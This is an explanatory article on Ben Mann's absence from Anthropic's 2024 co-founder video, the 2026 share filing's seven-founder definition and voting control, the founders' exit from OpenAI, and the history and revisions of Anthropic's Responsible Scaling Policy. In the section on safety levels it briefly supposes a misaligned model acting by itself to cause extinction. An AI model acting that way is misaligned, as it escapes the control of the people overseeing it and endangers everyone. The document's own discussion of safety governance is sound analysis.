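# Ben Mann and Anthropic's 2024 co-founder video "Building Anthropic"

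## Who speaks in the video, and why Ben Mann does not

"Building Anthropic | A conversation with our co-founders" is a 51-minute video published on 20 December 2024 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. In it, a group of the company's founders discuss how they came to work on AI, why they left OpenAI, how they use the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic's published rules requiring stronger safeguards for more dangerous models), and how a company with a safety mission copes with commercial pressure. Ben Mann does not speak in the video, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and interviewers, reference sites and sometimes the company itself call him a co-founder.

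The evidence for who speaks is mostly the names used in the video. The founders refer to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Chris Olah and Jack Clark by first name, and never say "Ben." They also mention people who are clearly not present, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Mike Krieger, the Instagram co-founder who had joined Anthropic, but not Mann. One viewer who published timestamped notes on the video credited remarks only to the same seven founders.

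Personal histories help tell the seven apart. The table lists the clues from the conversation beside the positions they held in October 2026, as given by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*.

| Founder | Post in October 2026 | Clue in the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Recalls writing the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while at Google |
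| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | Spent about five and a half years at the payments company Stripe before OpenAI |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | Takes the opening question by name; a physics professor for about six years |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | Replies when a colleague recalls helping to "recruit Sam" |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | Describes being responsible for compute at Anthropic |
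| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | Answers by name a question about interpretability work at Google |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | A former journalist who left the trade for AI in 2016 |

A transcript cannot rule out an eighth founder who was present but silent. The best evidence against this is reporting by Zara Stone of the San Francisco Standard that the video featured seven co-founders, which matches the seven names. Dina (2026) relays her reporting in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. Mann was very probably not there, and if he was, nobody spoke to him or about him.

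### The limits of the transcripts

The transcripts in circulation are machine-made and contain errors. In one, a founder lists tricks that might draw a dangerous ability out of a model, including "best event". The speaker almost certainly meant "best of N", which means sampling many answers and keeping the best one. The same transcript marks changes of speaker with a dash but doesn't name the speakers.

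Another machine transcript of the Anthropic video labels its speakers A to H, but the labels are too unreliable to show whether seven or eight people speak. The eighth label is therefore not evidence that Mann does. Speaker G has a single word, "Yes", directly after a colleague's impression of Dario Amodei saying yes, and Speaker C has only two short lines near the beginning. Speaker F is at least two people. One asks Dario Amodei how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came about, and he answers that Chris Olah knows the story. Olah's account of canvassing about 20 researchers at Google Brain for support is then labelled F as well. The transcript is also incomplete, since its time stamps stop at 10:33 and it skips from a remark about public worry over AI to the closing minutes of the talk.

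Lines can be reliably attributed only from the conversation itself or the viewer's notes. In the conversation, for example, the founder who praises the trust at the table must be Daniela Amodei, because a colleague soon takes up the same point with the words "building off Daniela". Another speaker recalls having had Daniela Amodei as a manager at OpenAI, apparently after a spell at Google Brain, but Olah and Brown had both worked at Brain, and nothing in the exchange shows which of them is talking. That line can be attributed only to "one of the founders". Guessing from tone or subject would be especially risky in Mann's case, because he shares so much of the others' background that many of the unattributed lines would sound natural coming from him.

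### Mann's career

Mann was a software engineer at Google before he joined OpenAI, according to the reference site Mythos. At OpenAI he helped develop GPT-3, the 2020 large language model, along with several other Anthropic founders. Transcripts Wiki's *Benjamin Mann* lists him among the first authors of the GPT-3 paper. One of the founders says in the video that everyone in the group had touched or worked on GPT-3, which would also be true of Mann. He left OpenAI with the group that started Anthropic, as Dina recounts, and has been with the company since its founding in January 2021.

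At Anthropic he became technical lead for product engineering, and later moved to Labs, the company's in-house incubator for experimental products. Transcripts Wiki says Mann founded the Labs team and that it produced Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Mythos says Labs began in mid-2024 and that Mann left product engineering to co-lead it only in January 2026. Both could be right if Mann started the team and formally took charge later, but neither site is a strong authority, so the dates should be treated with some caution.

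As of October 2026, Mann was co-leading Labs with Krieger, whom a founder singles out in the video for defending safety reasons not to ship a product yet. Mann has also taken a public position on policy, signing a letter from AI insiders to the US government in July 2026.

### Seven founders or eight

People count Anthropic's founders in two ways, and the difference is Mann.

The founders have mostly said that Anthropic had seven co-founders. Daniela Amodei told a Stanford audience in February 2024 that seven people had left OpenAI together and co-founded the company, in the talk published as Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). Dario Amodei gave the same number at a Bloomberg event that year, as did Tom Brown in August 2025 in Y Combinator's video *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025). In an interview on the transcript site Cockatoo, filmed in a San Francisco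 park, Dario Amodei again speaks of seven co-founders, including himself and his sister.

Sources outside the company commonly use the larger count. The investment research group Contrary Research lists Mann among the OpenAI employees who left to co-found Anthropic. Wikipedia also counts him as a co-founder, as do the people who interview him, including Lenny Rachitsky, who spoke with him on *Lenny's Podcast* in July 2025.

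When Anthropic opened an office in Singapore on 14 October 2026, it referred to "cofounder Ben Mann". But the San Francisco Standard noticed that the leadership page Anthropic had created that August leaves him out. On 26 October, Anthropic had to define "cofounder" in writing.

### What the IPO filing settles

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that US law requires before such a sale, the company refers to Dario and Daniela Amodei "together with our five other co-founders", making seven in all. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that Mann has been part of the company since its founding and is "often referred to as a co-founder", but says that the document's other references to co-founders do not include him.

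The definition matters because control of the company depends on it. Just before the offering closes, Anthropic is to issue one share of Class F stock to the Founder LLC, a limited liability company that the co-founders have set up. That share carries 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to stockholders generally, but has no economic value of its own. The LLC's members decide by majority how to cast the vote, so any four of the seven can settle it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Ordinary buyers of Class A shares get one vote per share and cannot outvote the Class F share even if all of them agree.

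Ownership alone would give the seven far less power than this. By Lichtenberg's figures, each holds about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, and together they hold about 10%. At the price investors paid in the spring of 2026, each stake would be worth around $14 billion. Mann's stake is unknown, because he does not appear in the filing's ownership table.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, limits the founders' control because it generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The Class F share carries no vote on those seats. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz nonetheless concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they choose, and that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to take over only once enough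 founders have left. Even if a founder departs, Mann will not necessarily join the group, because the seven can name successors in confidential ranked lists.

Anthropic also plans to issue another special stock, Class E, to its employees, excluding the co-founders, with a vote on certain limited matters. Because the filing doesn't count Mann among the "co-founders", its wording seems to make him eligible for this stock. He would then have a small formal say through Class E, which the seven cannot hold, but no part in the much larger say they share.

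An Anthropic spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard that Mann's role had not changed and that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", a reply that Dina also reports. The company therefore uses "co-founder" both in the ordinary sense, which can include anyone who was there at the start, as Mann was, and in the filing's sense, which means the seven people who belong to the Founder LLC.

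Anthropic gives no reason for leaving Mann out of the seven in either the footnote or the spokesperson's reply. The footnote comes closest, but its explanation is circular on this point, since it says Mann has no part in the Class F vote because he is not a member of the Founder LLC. The company says it trusts the seven because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but it does not say what equips them and not him. The lawyers who drafted the offering did not invent the smaller count, because Dario and Daniela Amodei were both using it in 2024, before the December video presented the same seven people as "our co-founders".

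## Leaving OpenAI and trust among the founders

Many of the seven founders in the video had known one another for years before they left OpenAI. Kaplan and Dario Amodei were friends in graduate school, where Amodei had a plan to do science in ways that would serve the public. Kaplan remembers it as "Project Vannevar". Olah met both of them when he was 19, on his first visit to the Bay Area, and later sat beside Amodei at Google Brain. Clark met Amodei in 2015 while trying to interview him at a conference. Daniela Amodei had worked for Greg Brockman at Stripe, and when Brockman was starting OpenAI, she introduced him to her brother, whom she described as the smartest person she knew.

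### The work on GPT-2 and GPT-3

The group came together at OpenAI by working on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, then on scaling laws research, and then on GPT-3. Scaling laws describe how a model improves as its developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). In Anthropic's video, one founder calls the group "the blob of people that were making things work".

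The founders describe this scaling work as part of safety. Dario Amodei had started a safety team at OpenAI, and its work included scaling research because the team thought good forecasts of AI progress would make people take safety seriously. The team also wanted to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Early language models were not capable enough for this to work, so the team built bigger ones.

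One founder recalls sitting in an English airport, using GPT-2 to write fake news articles, and messaging Amodei that the model could have huge policy implications. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. Another founder remembers the release as a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" that the group did together, and describes Anthropic as a much larger one.

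One co-founder says that by 2020, GPT-3 and the scaling laws had let them see what was coming, and that they would reach a point of no return if they didn't act soon and together. Another says none of them wanted to found a company, but they felt it was their duty. Daniela Amodei agrees, saying they couldn't go on doing their work where they were. Kaplan says he would never recommend founding a company and sees it only as a means to an end.

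The founders had helped create the urgency they describe. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei pushed for GPT-3 to be as large as possible and wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Hao disputes the idea that another company would soon have built such a model anyway, because she found that other companies and investors did not put comparable sums into scaling until after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

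### The founder who wanted a nonprofit

One founder did not want to leave OpenAI, having joined because it was a nonprofit where they could concentrate on safety. They also doubted that more AI labs would be good for the world. After the group decided to leave, they argued "for a long time" that it should set up a nonprofit and do only safety research. This founder recalls trusting Dario and Daniela Amodei on the decision, so must be one of the other five.

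They say pragmatism about the constraints changed their minds. They do not list these constraints, but Kaplan and Dario Amodei both mention the need for capital. The argument seems to be that the most useful safety research needs the most capable models, that building those models costs a great deal, and that a company can raise more money than a nonprofit can. Mann's experience supports the first claim. In the July 2025 interview, which Thompson (2025) published in transcript as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, he says the group tried a safety technique based on debate while at OpenAI and got basically no results because the models weren't good enough. He says the same technique now works.

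The founders ended up with something between the two. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. In its share-offering document, Anthropic describes that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

This answers the objection to a company better than the objection to another lab. A new lab can do good safety research and still make its competitors hurry. Dario Amodei had taken this danger seriously at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary of reporting by *The New Yorker*, his notes show that he argued for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. The clause would have OpenAI stop competing with any rival that came closer to building AGI (artificial general intelligence) safely, and give that rival its resources. It was his top safety demand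 at the time of Microsoft's investment in 2019. Less than two years later, he was starting a rival to OpenAI. The founders reply that a successful, safer company leads its competitors to become safer too, but that claim is about what happened after 2021, which they couldn't have known when they left.

### Mann's account and OpenAI's

The seven founders say surprisingly little about what was wrong at OpenAI, and none of them mentions Sam Altman, its chief executive. Daniela Amodei remembers that when she considered joining OpenAI, it had great people with good intentions but seemed "a little bit of a mess". The founder who wanted a nonprofit says only that OpenAI became less of a good fit.

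Mann decided to join OpenAI after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, in about 2016. He saw both the research and the commercial side of the company. He did research on GPT-3, gave demonstrations that helped OpenAI raise a billion dollars from Microsoft, and moved the model onto Microsoft's systems.

Mann recalls that "Sam", almost certainly Altman, talked about three tribes at OpenAI (safety, research and startup) that needed to be "kept in check with each other". Mann thought this was the wrong approach, because OpenAI's stated mission was to make the transition to AGI safe and beneficial. On that view, safety was the whole company's purpose, and treating it as one tribe's concern was already a compromise. "When push came to shove," he says, the people who left felt that safety wasn't the top priority. He concedes that someone could reasonably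 have disagreed, for instance if they thought that safety would be easy to solve or that disaster was extremely unlikely.

Mann describes those who left as "basically the leads of all safety teams at OpenAI". The episode summary in Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment* expands this to "the entire safety team", which Mann did not say. His own version is also a little too strong. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI, left at around the same time but started a separate research organisation. Still, the group included senior safety people. Daniela Amodei had been vice president of safety and policy, and Dario Amodei vice president of research.

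OpenAI described the parting in much friendlier terms. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) said that Dario Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Altman wished them well and called making AI safer "a company-wide priority". Earlier that month, Amodei had told staff that the two sides shared the same goal. Companies rarely air their quarrels in such announcements, so the friendly tone is weak evidence of a friendly parting. Altman's words are also compatible with Mann's complaint, since safety could be a company-wide priority without being the top one.

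The same announcement supports Mann's story in one respect. OpenAI said it was reorganising to focus more on integrating "research, product, and safety", and gave part of that job to Mira Murati, its new senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Research, product and safety are nearly the same three groups Mann remembers, and a company would have little reason to integrate them if they already worked as one group. Hao, who did not work for either company, also refers to OpenAI's "Safety clan".

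But the safety tribe did have influence over research at OpenAI, even if it lacked other kinds of power. In the announcement, OpenAI credited Amodei with setting its research direction jointly with Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. Amodei's team had also led the work on GPT-3, the company's largest model.

Some of OpenAI's other leaders later shared the doubts about Altman. Fortune (2025), citing Hao, reports that Murati told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI, and that Sutskever did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button". Both had stayed when the Amodeis left, so they were not defending Anthropic's founding story. But their remarks are about Altman's leadership in 2023 and do not show how OpenAI ranked safety in 2020.

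However, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August 2024, said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research. In a statement quoted by DatacenterDynamics, he said OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He had no obvious need to flatter his old employer, although people who leave a company often do. The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that there was a real dispute over priorities in 2020, but it doesn't show that OpenAI neglected safety.

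### Trust, low ego and the three tribes

Daniela Amodei calls the trust "at this table" a strategic advantage, and says she is proudest of how well the shared mission has spread to a much larger staff. Her colleagues credit her with keeping hiring standards high, which they jokingly call "keeping out the clowns". They say Anthropic has little office politics, which one puts down to "low ego" and another to the interview process and the kind of people it brings in. One founder says they learned in the early days to make fewer promises and keep more of them.

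One founder also describes the dysfunction the founders want to avoid, in which parts of a company believe they have different goals or suspect each other of undermining their work. Later, a founder gives an example in which safety staff insist on one thing, product staff on another and research staff on a third, and the leaders have to choose between them while knowing less than any of the groups. This matches Mann's description of OpenAI, except that he says "startup" instead of "product". The founders do not name OpenAI here, but they had all worked together there before Anthropic, and it was very probably on their minds.

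Mann's story is therefore a good example of the danger the founders describe, but it doesn't independently confirm it. He left OpenAI with the same people, has worked with them since, and gave his interview seven months after the video came out.

Tribes can also be useful, because a safety team with its own loyalties may object more loudly than one that has accepted the company's overall plan. The founders instead try to make everyone aware of the same trade-offs, so that engineers think about safety and safety researchers think about products, and they say the Responsible Scaling Policy helps with this. The approach works well if the shared plan is right, but if the plan is wrong, a company that hires for agreement may be slow to find out. One founder says that staff who are not aligned with the company's safety values either learn to "get with the program or it doesn't work out". Dario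 Amodei warns in the same conversation that an apparent consensus in the wider AI field can be "herding behavior" that merely looks mature. A close group of friends running a company can make the same mistake.

### Meta's offers and what retention shows

Mann uses nearly the same words as the founders, calling the culture "very ego-less" and saying that people "just want the right thing to happen". He also offers some evidence from July 2025, when Meta was trying to hire leading AI researchers with packages reported at $100 million. Mann was "pretty sure" the figure was real, and thought that much over four years was cheap for someone who could make a company's models even a few percent more efficient to run. He said Anthropic had been "maybe much less affected" than its rivals because his colleagues reasoned that at Meta they could at best make money, while at Anthropic they could affect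 the future of humanity.

This would be better evidence if Mann said how many people received offers, how many refused and how many left. He says he does not blame those who accept.

The choice was also less stark than he suggests, because staying at Anthropic turned out to be extremely lucrative. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported talks that would value the company at $350 billion, up from $183 billion. That November it went public at about $1.5 trillion. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) expects many employees to become millionaires as they sell their shares. Someone who turned down Meta in 2025 might have done so because they believed in the mission, because they expected their shares to rise, or both.

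All seven co-founders in the video were still at Anthropic in October 2026, nearly six years after it began, and so was Mann. At OpenAI, only three of the eleven original founders remained by August 2024, according to TechCrunch. Schulman is a small counterexample, since he left Anthropic in early 2025 after about six months.

The founders' similar shareholdings are perhaps the best outside evidence of low ego. By Lichtenberg's count, the largest stake is 244 million shares and the smallest 232 million, a difference of about 5%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has the sixth-largest stake of the seven. Founders often fight over the size of their stakes, and a chief executive with a large ego would probably have asked for more. It is unknown whether Mann's stake is similar.

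The culture below the top is much harder to judge. One founder acknowledges in the video that "we all have a different vantage point than average". Founders choose whom they hire, and employees have good reasons not to complain to them. There is some evidence that the staff share the founders' ideals. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of them take part in a programme for donating their shares, though Anthropic encourages this by adding up to three shares for every one they pledge. However, there are also reports of internal conflict in 2026. The founders' praise is fairly weak evidence of what it is like to work for them, though it is good evidence of how they get on with one another.

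### The 80% pledge

The founders also offer a pledge as a sign of their motives. "We did the 80% pledge thing," one says in the video, recalling that everyone thought it was obvious. They never explain what the pledge is.

Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their personal shares in Anthropic. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a public essay in January 2026, arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects. Anthropic confirmed it in the October share-offering document, which Sataua (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Kaplan and Amodei's interest in giving predates the company. Pollard reports that, as doctoral students, they once spent a car journey to a fellowship event discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

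The seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. Eighty percent of those shares would be worth about $79 billion at $58.90 each, the price in the last private funding round, and about $112 billion at the offering price of $83. This is separate from the employees' donations and from the 5% of its shares that Anthropic has put into its own charitable fund.

The founders have verifiably given very little of it so far. Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million shares once owned by Dario Amodei now sit in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors give up ownership but can recommend where the money goes. These shares would be worth about $380 million at the offering price and make up roughly 2% of what he would otherwise hold. Such funds have no annual payout requirement, so the donation may not have reached a working charity. Most of the founders' other shares are locked up until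 well into 2027.

The founders also aren't obliged to follow through. Canelakes notes that Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have yet to settle the timing and recipients. If they keep their word, each will still have about $4 billion at the offering price. They will also keep their power. Sataua points out that a founder can stay in the Founder LLC, which controls the special voting share, with only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the offering. The pledge is therefore a reason to think that the seven aren't chiefly after money, and a stronger one if they carry it out, but it isn't evidence of whether they want control.

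There is no public evidence that Mann has made the same pledge. He doesn't mention it in the July 2025 interview, and Anthropic's statement that its co-founders "have each pledged" doesn't cover him, because the document doesn't count him among the co-founders. He may have pledged privately or joined the employees' programme.

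## The Responsible Scaling Policy as a working rule

The founders credit the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with much of the unity they describe. In Anthropic's video, one founder recalls that it grew out of discussions with Paul Christiano in late 2022 about whether to cap the scaling of models until researchers had solved certain safety problems. The speaker is very probably Dario Amodei, because Daniela Amodei soon names "Dario and Paul" first among the people behind the policy's main ideas. A single point where a company stops and then starts again seemed strange, so they replaced the cap with a series of thresholds. At each one, a company would test whether its model had become dangerous and add stronger safeguards if it had.

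They also thought rivals would be less likely to adopt a policy that came from a competitor, so Christiano went off to design it. The founder says Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of Christiano's announcement. The public dates don't quite fit this, because Anthropic's first version took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before the post that Anthropic cites for the general framework. That post came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then part of Christiano's organisation. Christiano may have presented the idea less publicly before then. Anthropic helped to shape the framework rather than simply adopting an outside standard.

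### How the rule worked in December 2024

When the video came out, the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was two months old. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

The policy depended on two capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, chosen in advance, at which the existing safeguards stop being enough. A model would cross the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, acquire and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cross the second if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic also watched for the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks,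 but set no threshold for it.

The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level had a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. All of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, whose security could probably stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, as well as theft by criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, though not by a state programme aimed at Anthropic. The company expected ASL-3 security to require 5–10% of its staff.

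Testing began with a quick check of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to be fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. If the model qualified, staff mapped the most likely ways it could cause catastrophe and ran evaluations to test whether it had specific dangerous abilities. They had to try hard to draw out its abilities, including from versions without safety training, because an attacker might steal the model or get around its refusals. They also forecast how much its results would improve before the next round of testing.

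Anthropic had to show that the model was well short of each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, which meant adopting the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model didn't need ASL-4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, made the final decision. They shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

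If the safeguards weren't ready, the same two people could approve interim measures that gave equal assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. If those weren't good enough either, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need these restrictions rarely. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of the 2024 text, noticed that the duty to inform the board and the trust before going ahead didn't cover interim measures, so there was less oversight when the required safeguards weren't ready.

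### The founders' arguments and the objections

Tom Brown compares the RSP with the US Constitution. He argues that the country stays stable partly because every American thinks the Constitution matters and gets angry when someone violates it. He calls the RSP "the holy document for Anthropic" and thinks it deserves so many drafts for that reason. Daniela Amodei loves the comparison. She adds that a constitution needs courts, a legislature and a presidency around it, and says Anthropic is learning the same lesson.

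The comparison between the RSP and the US Constitution is weakest on who can change and interpret the rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Where the 2024 text was unintentionally ambiguous, one of those two officers decided what it meant. The people bound by the RSP could therefore interpret it and start rewriting it. The Constitution is much harder to amend, and the judges who interpret it don't report to the president.

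Brown also has a more practical use for the policy. As the founder responsible for computing power, he deals with outsiders who expect AI to progress slowly. He can tell them that extreme measures will apply only if models become extremely capable, and they can agree to that without sharing his forecast.

Dario Amodei values the RSP because it blocks any team that is out of line with the company's safety values, which makes safety a requirement in product planning. Chris Olah argues that if poor progress on safety can stop a launch, every team has a reason to want better progress. He also sees an advantage outside the company, because if Anthropic ever had to announce that it couldn't make a model safe, it would do so with evidence and under a framework that people already knew.

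The viewer who published notes on the video replied that both men would be right if the RSP were stronger. The viewer called the policy unambitious and insufficient to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, and ASL-3 might not be enough for the most capable models it covered. This objection is serious because Olah's incentives work only if teams believe the block is real. The procedure was also incomplete, because Anthropic had to check an ASL-3 model against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it and had not yet written those thresholds.

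Daniela Amodei wants the policy to be simple enough for everyone at the company to use. She would like any employee to be able to name its main goals and the current ASL, just as a factory worker can spot a seat belt that doesn't connect properly. She also thinks a written rule stops people from using the word "safety" to force or derail a decision. A colleague adds that a building whose fire alarm goes off every week is unsafe, because everyone learns to ignore the alarm.

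The same viewer doubted that the RSP mattered as much to most staff as the founders suggested. Another commenter thought such policies were too vague to create shared understanding, and proposed surveying employees to find out. A survey would be a fair test, and a better one than the impressions of seven people who helped write or run the policy.

Jared Kaplan agrees with his colleagues' arguments but thinks they understate the difficulty. He says the technology is so new that there is a big grey area between clearly dangerous and clearly safe, and that making the policy work was "much harder and more complicated than I anticipated". Another founder replies that this is why they should make their mistakes early, while the stakes are lower.

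Another founder says part of the difficulty is that testers can easily show what a model can do but not what it can't, because they may have missed a technique that would have worked. The founder's examples include chain of thought, where the model reasons step by step, and sampling many answers to keep the best. Anthropic had admitted two months earlier that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as these. It had also finished its latest round of evaluations three days late, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the old policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible, and it deserves credit for publishing them.

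But Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced". The viewer thought the rewrite mostly just relaxed the rules.

### Mann's account of the safety levels

Mann described the levels in the July 2025 interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force by then, so it is the right version to compare with his description.

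| Level | Mann's description | The policy in July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-3 | Perhaps a little risk of harm, but not significant | For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to acquire and use weapons of mass destruction; its security half also for models that could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher |
| ASL-4 | Significant loss of life if a bad actor misuses the model | Expected for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme; its security half, at minimum, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress |
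| ASL-5 | Potentially extinction, through misuse or a misaligned model acting by itself | No such standard |

Mann's account of ASL-3 is too mild, since its threshold concerns catastrophic weapons. He may have meant the risk that remained once the safeguards were in place. A moment later he says that ASL-3 models gave "somewhat significant" help to someone trying to make a bioweapon, which is closer to the policy. He describes the experiment behind this claim as a comparison with Google search, which fits the policy's method of comparing full access to a model with the online resources of 2023.

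Mann is roughly right about the severity of ASL-4, but mass death was already the worry at ASL-3. For weapons, the levels differ mainly in that ASL-3 concerns help to amateurs, while ASL-4 concerns help to experts working for a state. Mann leaves out automated AI research, which later became the most important threshold. The policy had no counterpart to his ASL-5. Its nearest label, "AI R&D-5", was a research threshold that required at least ASL-4 security. He also treats the levels as grades of model, although Anthropic had redefined them as sets of safeguards in October 2024.

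Mann had been at the company from the start and was a technical lead, yet he gave only a loose version of the levels. In a podcast, this matters mainly because of the standard Daniela Amodei set. One interview is weak evidence, but it supports the sceptics' view.

### ASL-3 in use, and the revisions

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, according to the summary of a company announcement in MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. This is the best evidence for the founders' case, because Anthropic followed the policy's requirement to assume the worst if it couldn't rule out danger.

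That same month, however, Anthropic made the standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the threats ASL-3 security must guard against. The previous version had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal it. The argument is sensible, but the timing looks a little suspicious because Anthropic eased the standard in the month it first had to meet it.

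*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company document of that name, highlights an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, the automated filters that help stop people from using the models for weapons. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk, though it still rated the risk no worse than "low". In the video, Daniela Amodei had predicted that safety would usually fail because "the wires don't connect", and the gap looks very much like an example.

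Anthropic's log lists seven revisions after the video.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy; introduced safety roadmaps and regular risk reports |
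| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold; let Anthropic share unredacted risk reports with as few as 200 employees |

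The critics turned out to be right about ASL-4. In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define each level's evaluations by the time it had built models at the level below, arguing that capabilities don't come in neat groups. In version 3.0, it gave up specific lists of safeguards for future levels, so it never wrote the ASL-4 standard. It kept the ASL labels only for protections it already had.

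Version 3.2 gave the trust a little of the independence needed for Daniela Amodei's comparison with courts to hold. Version 3.4 went against her hope of an informed workforce by pulling back from Anthropic's earlier promise to give the full reports to all staff with regular clearance.

### The promise to hold back a model

The February 2026 rewrite changed the policy's most important promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

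Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must wait until it matches their safety. Anthropic has no duty to wait if some rivals are close behind and careless, which is the case most people worry about.

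Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This could well be true. But Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before anyone had tested it.

The earlier promise also had an exception. A footnote in the 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Under that version, Anthropic had to halt unless it could justify an exception, whereas now it continues by default and has to halt only if particular facts about competitors hold.

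In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company can do that, and the addition doesn't restore the commitment. Mowshowitz read the October share-offering document and concluded that Anthropic would not slow its progress on its own. The 2026 text therefore did not keep the promise that was in force when the founders recorded their conversation. This weakens Olah's argument most, because a team that falls behind on safety can still hope its model will be allowed through given the state of the competition.

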